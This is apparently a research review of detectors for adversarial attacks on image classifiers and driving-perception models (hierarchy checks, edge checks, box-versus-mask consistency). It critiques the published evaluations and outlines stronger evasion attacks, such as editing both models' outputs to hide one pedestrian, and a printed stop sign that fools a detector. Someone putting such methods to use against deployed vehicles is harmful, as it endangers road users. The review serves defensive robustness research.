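The improved attack shows that GMLA-β had difficulty changing five labels in a network with thousands of them mainly because of how it combined its losses. Results from GMLA-β alone would therefore make the network seem better protected than it is. Similarly, in Carlini and Wagner's test of the dropout detector, a badly chosen loss had made the detector look stronger than it was.

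GMLA-α did about as well as the improved attack for three or more targets, although it isn't designed to keep the other labels unchanged. With five targets, it changed 0.88% of the unrelated labels, or roughly 84 of 9,600, compared with about six for the improved attack. The consistency check probably missed most of those changes because the OpenImages hierarchy covers only 600 of the labels. Adding labels to a network doesn't help catch attacks that disturb unrelated labels unless the hierarchy includes the added labels.

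The improved attack can still sometimes be detected. With four targets on OpenImages, about 18% of successful attacks produced labels that contradicted the hierarchy. On the smaller datasets with one target, the share ranged from 0.6% for ML-GCN on Pascal-VOC to 11% for a network called ML-Decoder on NUS-WIDE. The attacks were designed to produce consistent labels but didn't include a check that the labels were consistent, so an attacker with a copy of the network could do better by retrying offline, as with AmI.

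### False alarms

Neither paper reports the check's false positive rate, which is how often the networks' predictions break the hierarchy on unaltered images. If predictions broke the hierarchy on half of unaltered images, catching 71.9% of attacks would be only a modest improvement on rejecting half of all images at random.

Contradiction rates measured on other networks range from about 1% to more than 90%. In *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024) trained networks to give each image one broad label and one narrow label, such as "tank" and "T-72". The two labels contradicted each other on 1.19% of test images from 50 ImageNet classes, 3.02% from 36 OpenImages classes and 7.77% from a set of military vehicles.

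Kricheli and colleagues had only two levels, and their networks always chose exactly one label at each. Independent yes-or-no outputs can contradict each other in many more ways. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) wrote 243 rules for 41 labels in driving videos, for example that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. All six networks they tested broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions, at every threshold used to decide whether a label was present. A detector based on those rules would reject nearly everything. Giunchiglia and colleagues also correct the outputs until they obey every rule, which would stop the false alarms but leave no violations to detect.

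The GMLA-β results are indirect evidence about the false positive rate in the 2022 tests. The attack holds all labels outside the target's family fixed, so a contradiction already present elsewhere in the tree should usually remain and trigger the global check. Yet the check caught 0% of these attacks. Perhaps the networks almost never made contradictory predictions on ordinary images, which would mean a low false positive rate. But the 0% could also arise if the tests included only images with consistent predictions, or if the attack pulled the other labels towards their correct values, removing existing contradictions.

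### Later attacks and defences

An attacker may not need the network's gradients for every image. In 2024, Mahmood and Elhamifar found that their consistent attack transferred to other networks better than the ordinary attacks did when they enlarged the perturbations to an ε of 0.1. In *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* (2025), they built perturbations that work on many images. They learn one perturbation for each label and add up those for the labels they want to remove. On OpenImages, with a perturbation budget of 0.05, this removed 20 labels at once from 95.2% of images.

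They did not test these perturbations against a hierarchy check. In principle, an attacker could add together the existing perturbations for "bicycle", "wheeled vehicle" and the other parent labels to produce a consistent set of labels. But the combined perturbation for 20 labels also changed 1.67% of the other labels, and some of those changes could contradict the hierarchy.

Other recent work on networks that predict several labels mostly ignores consistency. *MLA-CoE* (2026) attacks ML-GCN on Pascal-VOC using only the predicted labels. It measures success and the size of the perturbation, but not whether the labels agree. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) cites the 2024 attack and presents a defence with mathematical guarantees against adversarial patches, but not against small changes spread over the whole image.

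Nobody appears to have tested a defence against the hierarchy-aware attacks. The rule-based detector of Melacci and colleagues is an obvious candidate, which the 2024 paper cites but does not attack. Rules such as "every cat is an animal" would catch a child label predicted without its parent, a combination that Mahmood and Elhamifar's conditions allow. This would make it harder to add an object label, but not to remove one with GMLA-β, which also removes the label's children.

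## Object detection checked against image segmentation

A consistency check can compare where objects are in an image as well as what they are. For example, a self-driving car may run one model that draws a labelled box around every pedestrian and vehicle in each camera image, and another that marks which pixels belong to each one. If the labels or positions from the two models don't match, someone may have tampered with the image.

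Chen and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm turned this idea into a detector for adversarial examples, building on an earlier check that compares segmentation with distance estimates. They presented it at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on robotic systems and posted the full paper in August 2026.

### Edges in segmentation and depth

*Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes the earlier check. The network has a shared backbone with one head for segmentation and one for depth. A class and a distance can't be compared directly, so the check compares edges. A car's outline usually appears in the photograph, in the segmentation as a change of class, and in the depth map as a jump in distance.

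1. Extract the edges from the photograph and from both outputs.
2. Compare them in pairs: photograph with segmentation, photograph with depth, and segmentation with depth. The measure is structural similarity (SSIM), which compares patterns in small patches instead of single pixels.
3. Reject the image if at least two of the three similarities fall below their thresholds.

An extra loss during training encourages matching edges, so that a disturbance is easier to detect later. This raised the detection rate against FGSM on Cityscapes from 70% to 75%, averaged over six perturbation sizes.

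The next table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 5%, with ε on a scale from 0 to 255. KITTI is another dataset of street scenes. The PGD attack targets only the segmentation.

| Detection rate (%) | ε = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, PGD | 10 | 37 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Cityscapes, random noise | 11 | 49 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| KITTI, PGD | 6 | 5 | 31 | 71 | 96 | 91 |
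| KITTI, random noise | 6 | 12 | 49 | 96 | 100 | 100 |

The check missed 29% of PGD attacks on KITTI at an ε of 8, although Klingner and colleagues write that it reliably detects all perturbations of that size or larger. Their claim holds for PGD on Cityscapes. They acknowledge that PGD at an ε of 4 or less can badly mislead the network without being detected, and that the check may also miss perturbations confined to a small part of the image.

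The check flagged random (Gaussian) noise at least as often as PGD at every size, so it probably responds in part to graininess in the photograph. Noise creates false edges between neighbouring pixels, and two of the three comparisons use the photograph's edges. Comparing only the photograph with the depth map gave an average detection rate of 73% against FGSM on Cityscapes, 2 percentage points below the full check, so agreement between the two tasks added little.

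Some harmful changes leave the edges untouched. If an attacker relabels every pixel of a pedestrian as "pole", the outline doesn't move, provided nothing next to it is also a pole. The check also divides the inverse depth by its average over the image before extracting edges, so it can't detect a doubling of every distance, even though that would make a car brake too late.

Klingner and colleagues tested an attack designed with knowledge of the check. It raises the losses of both tasks while lowering the edge loss used in training. At an ε of 4 on Cityscapes, the check caught 84% of attacks without the edge term, 85% with the term at a weight of 0.01, and 83% at a weight of 1. They conclude that even an attacker with full knowledge cannot fool the check. But increasing the weight a hundredfold made almost no difference, so the term may have been too weak to affect the attack. The edge loss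 cannot exceed 2, whereas the segmentation loss has no upper limit, and they tried no weight above 1.

### Matching boxes with masks

Chen and colleagues use whole objects instead of edges. Their object detection model outputs a labelled box for each object, while their instance segmentation model outputs a labelled mask for each object, so two neighbouring cars get separate masks. Each mask also comes with a box, and the check compares these boxes with those from the detection model, without using the masks' outlines.

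Two detections match if they have the same label and their boxes overlap enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Chen and colleagues give 50% as an example threshold.

With m matches among N_box boxes and N_mask masks, the score is the harmonic mean of the two matched shares:

C = 2 · (m/N_box) · (m/N_mask) / (m/N_box + m/N_mask) = 2m / (N_box + N_mask)

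Suppose the box model finds 10 objects, the mask model finds 8, and 7 of them match. The matched shares are 0.70 for the boxes and 0.875 for the masks, and the score is 14/18, or 0.78. The system rejects the image if the score is below a threshold.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two shares, so many false boxes from one model lower the score even if the other model's objects all have matches. A few missing objects hardly affect it. The table shows hypothetical attacks on a street scene in which both models find the same ten objects before the attack.

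| Effect of the attack | Boxes | Masks | Matches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Adds 40 false boxes | 50 | 10 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Hides six objects from the box model | 4 | 10 | 4 | 0.57 |
| Hides one pedestrian from the box model | 9 | 10 | 9 | 0.95 |
| Hides one pedestrian from both models | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1.00 |

Chen and colleagues say that, for one of their models, a threshold of 0.75 is high enough to cause false alarms and 0.2 is low enough to miss attacks. At 0.5, an attacker could hide six of the ten objects from the box model and still pass the check. Chen and colleagues present their check as an improvement on the edge comparison because it works wherever the perturbation is. It does register a local disagreement, but the score averages that disagreement over every object in the picture, and in traffic an attacker may need to hide only one pedestrian.

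### Eleven models and thirty pairs

Chen and colleagues tested the check on 1,000 images from BDD100K, a large public collection of driving scenes. They used six box models and five mask models, which form 30 pairs. Each model has its own backbone weights, so two models with "the same backbone" share only its design. Most of the backbones are ResNets with 50 or 101 layers, and the others are the transformers Swin and PVT.

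The attacks targeted each of the 11 models separately, using PGD with 40 steps and an L∞ budget of 16/255. None accounted for the check or the second model.

The AUC was above 85% for every pair, whichever model was the target. Most pairs exceeded 95%, and the best reached 99.9%. The best pairs combined similar designs, such as Faster R-CNN for boxes and Mask R-CNN for masks, both with ResNet backbones.

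The budget of 16/255 is twice the usual 8/255, and a larger perturbation helps this check because it disrupts the outputs more visibly. Chen and colleagues measured the damage at smaller budgets by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses objects, misplaces them or detects objects that aren't there. The attack in this table targets Faster R-CNN.

| ε (out of 255) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
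|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 28.4 | 25.4 | 18.7 | 4.2 | 0.18 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 18.9 | 17.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 1.5 |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, Faster R-CNN had already lost 86% of its score. Chen and colleagues report that the check's AUC falls as the budget shrinks, but they show this only as curves. An attacker who knows about the check therefore has a reason to use a budget well below 16/255, the one used for their main results.

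### Why similar backbones did best

An attack on one model often damages another, and the backbone largely determines how much. These are the mAP scores of three models under attacks aimed at different targets:

| Target of the attack | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 (boxes) | Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 (masks) | Mask2Former, Swin (masks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 19.8 | 21.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
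| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 0.34 | 0.6 | 7.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin | 18.4 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 8.8 | 0.01 | 9.7 |
| Mask2Former, Swin | 24.7 | 13.4 | 2.8 |

An attack on RetinaNet made Faster R-CNN fail almost completely when both had a ResNet-50 backbone, even though they are different kinds of object detector. An attack on Faster R-CNN with a Swin backbone did far less harm to Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone.

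Chen and colleagues found that an attack was easier to detect when it fooled both models than when it fooled only the target, because the models made different mistakes. Under an attack on Faster R-CNN, both Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN detected objects that did not exist, but Faster R-CNN detected many more, especially riders and motorcycles. The false objects also differed in size between the two models.

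Suppose that a scene contains ten objects and an attack fools only the box model, which reports four real objects and 20 false ones. The mask model still finds all ten. The four matches account for eight of the 34 detections across both models, for a score of 8/34, or 0.24. If the attack also makes the mask model report one real object and 20 false ones, and only the real object matches, the score drops to 2/45, or 0.04, so the attack becomes easier to detect when it harms the second model more.

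Similar pairs also agreed more often on unaltered images, which leaves a wider gap between ordinary and attacked scores. Mask2Former did badly partly because it reported many objects even on unaltered images, which narrowed this gap. Its mAP was still the highest of the five mask models. Average precision ranks detections by confidence, so extra low-confidence objects barely lower it, while the consistency score counts each detection equally. Ignoring more of the low-confidence detections might improve the pairs that include Mask2Former, so its results are weak evidence against mixing backbones.

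Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues, in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, recommend the reverse, pairing image classifiers with different structures. They argue that such classifiers disagree most under attack, because a gradient-based attack exploits the structure of its target. Their detector feeds the softmax outputs of both classifiers to a third, which is trained to recognise combinations that suggest an attack. With two different networks on CIFAR-10, it caught between 91% and 97% of four kinds of gradient-based attack, none of which was designed to evade the detector.

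The two recommendations fit different kinds of output. A CIFAR-10 classifier outputs one of ten labels, so two fooled classifiers can easily output the same wrong one. But for two fooled driving models to agree, they would have to output the same positions and labels for dozens of nonexistent objects, which is very unlikely by chance.

The advantage of similar backbones also depends on the attack disrupting the outputs indiscriminately. Chen and colleagues used PGD without a target, to make the outputs as wrong as possible. If an attacker instead hides a single pedestrian from the box model, and the effect carries over to the mask model, the outputs still match. For that kind of attack, a pair of models between which attacks transfer easily could be the worst choice, even if the attacker doesn't know about the check.

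### Attacks on both models

An attacker who knows about both models can raise both losses at once. Chen and colleagues call this the joint attack. For their adaptive attack they add a term that rewards agreement, and PGD then maximises

β · L_con + (1 − β) · (L_box + L_mask)

L_con is the cosine similarity between the two models' candidate objects, computed before each model removes duplicates. The weight β sets how much agreement matters compared with damage.

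| | Consistency score | Box mAP | Mask mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.91 | 29.8 | 19.8 |
| Attack on the box model | 0.10 | 0.04 | 7.1 |
| Attack on the mask model | 0.06 | 18.2 | 0.01 |
| Joint attack | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Adaptive attack | 0.52 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Even without rewarding agreement between the outputs, the joint attack scored more than three times as high as either single-model attack. Rewarding agreement raised the score to 0.52, while both models remained almost useless. The AUC fell as β rose, reaching 0.95 at the highest reported β, 0.995. Chen and colleagues conclude that the defence is effective against adaptive attacks, though they note that the high AUC leaves room to improve their loss function.

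The worst case may be much worse than an AUC of 0.95 suggests. The AUC was still falling as β rose, and a detector with an AUC that high can miss many attacks, as feature squeezing did.

The agreement term is also a poor stand-in for the score. It compares candidates by cosine similarity, while the score counts final objects that have the same label and overlap enough. For example, take two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one with corners at (100, 100) and (200, 200) and the other shifted 30 pixels in both directions. If cosine similarity is computed on the corner coordinates as a list of four numbers, it is 0.999, but the IoU is only 0.32, so the boxes don't match. An attack can therefore almost maximise such a term without raising the score.

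Tramèr and colleagues found that many published tests of defences used attacks whose loss was a poor proxy for success. Such an attack can fail even with a perfect optimiser, so running it for more steps would not help.

The attack also makes its own task harder by demanding as much damage as possible. Two models in chaos rarely agree, as the single-model attacks showed. A consistent attack would start from the correct outputs, which already agree, and change only what the attacker cares about. The attacker would record both models' outputs for the original image, delete one pedestrian from both lists, and use the edited lists y′ as targets. PGD would then minimise

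L_box(x′, y′_box) + L_mask(x′, y′_mask)

This attack uses only the models' ordinary training losses and needs no gradient through the matching step. If it succeeds, every other object keeps its match, and the score stays about the same as on the unaltered image. Nobody appears to have tried it on this detector.

A related method, the context check, looks for objects that don't fit the rest of the scene. *ADC* (2021) presents attacks that fool both an object detector and its context check. On two standard datasets, the attacks typically fooled the detector more than 85% of the time and evaded the check more than 80% of the time.

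Chen and colleagues don't name the pair of models they used for their aware attacks, but we can identify it from the scores. Those for unaltered images and for both single-model attacks all match RetinaNet with a PVT backbone and Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. These backbones are very different, so this is not the kind of pair that Chen and colleagues recommend. The appendices give more results for the joint attack but don't name another pair, and their results for individual pairs cover only unaware attacks.

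The recommended pairs could well do worse against an attacker who knows about the check. Attacking Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone alone cut the mAP of Mask R-CNN from 19.8 to 1.5, so the two models respond to many of the same changes in the image. In the linear model of an attack on several heads, changing a second output takes little extra perturbation when the gradients are similar. Whether the two models would also detect matching objects is unknown. The 99.9% and the 0.95 come from different pairs, so they don't measure how much detection one system loses when the attacker learns about the check.

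### The comparison with RobustDet

Chen and colleagues compare their check with RobustDet, a defence that Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) introduced in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*. RobustDet is designed to find the right objects despite the attack, rather than to reject the image. A small extra network estimates whether the image is adversarial, and the box model adjusts its filter weights based on that estimate.

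To include RobustDet in the test, Chen and colleagues built its adjustable filters into Faster R-CNN. They counted an attack as "detected" if the defended model's output matched the true objects closely enough, by the same score and threshold they used in their own check.

| | Boxes checked against masks | RobustDet's method |
|---|---|---|
| "Detection rate" | 99.9% | 19% |
| What counts as a success | The system rejects the image | The output matches the true objects |
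| Target of the attack | The box model only | The defended model itself |
| Size of the models | 350 MB | 643 MB |
| Images per second | 20 | 11 |

The two percentages measure different kinds of success. When RobustDet succeeds, the car still has the approximate positions of the other vehicles. A successful check shows only that the image is unreliable, so the car needs another sensor or a safe way to stop.

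The attacks were also unequal. Chen and colleagues ran PGD on the defended RobustDet model but tested their own check on images made to fool Faster R-CNN alone, so the attack targeted only half of the system. An equal test would have used the joint or adaptive attack on the same pair of models.

The 19% figure also has no baseline from unaltered images. Adding the filters cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 30.2 to 19.8 before any attack, so the defended model would probably fail to match the true objects in many ordinary images too. Under attack, its mAP was 6.2, compared with 0.18 for the undefended model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that better training settings might raise both of the defended model's scores. The defence reduced accuracy much less in the original work, where the defended model scored 75.4 on unaltered Pascal-VOC images, compared with 77.5 for the same box model without the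 defence.

RobustDet is a weak baseline in any case. Dong and colleagues reported a score of 41.5 on Pascal-VOC under a PGD attack on the class labels, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, repeated the attack with the released code and model. They kept the budget but made each step a quarter as large, and the score fell to 0.7, below the 1.3 of an undefended model. RobustDet's network for recognising adversarial images did so only when the perturbations were large, and several small steps evaded it.

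Li and colleagues also offer a stronger point of comparison. They started from a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet, then trained the whole box model on adversarial examples. On Pascal-VOC, their Faster R-CNN scored 69.7 on unaltered images and 32.2 under the attack on class labels, while an undefended Faster R-CNN scored 80.4 and 0.1, respectively. Chen and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison.

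### Speed, false alarms and a printed stop sign

The check takes very little computation because it only compares two short lists of boxes. Most of the added computation comes from running the second model, but a car that already runs both models needs no extra computation for it. The whole system processed 20 images per second. Klingner and colleagues reached the same speed with two heads on a shared backbone, though on different hardware.

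A camera that delivers 20 images per second produces 72,000 an hour, so even a low false positive rate would cause frequent false alarms. The 5% rate that Klingner and colleagues used would mean 3,600 false alarms an hour, and a rate of 0.1% would still mean 72. Requiring several rejections in a row would remove isolated false alarms, but consecutive images look alike, so the errors would often come in runs. Chen and colleagues report a detection rate of 99.9% but give no threshold or false positive rate, so readers can't work out how often their system would interrupt an ordinary drive.

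Chen and colleagues also tested the check on a road, using a method from *ShapeShifter* (2018) for printing altered stop signs that fool Faster R-CNN from many distances and angles. They printed a sign that their box model would miss and drove a test car towards it from 50 metres away. At 25 and 20 metres, the box model failed to report the stop sign, but the mask model still found it. The check ran on the car's processor and logged an alert, though the alert did not reach the driving software.

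The test shows that the disagreement can survive printing, distance and a real camera. However, it attacked only one model, and Chen and colleagues do not report the number of runs or the false alarm rate. The result of the check also depends on how many other objects are in view. If the sign is the only object, the box model finds nothing and the mask model finds one object, so no pair matches and the check can reject the image. At a busy junction where both models agree on ten other objects, the same missing sign gives a score of 20/21, or 0.95. That is higher than the 0.91 that Chen and colleagues measured for unaltered images in their test of aware attacks.
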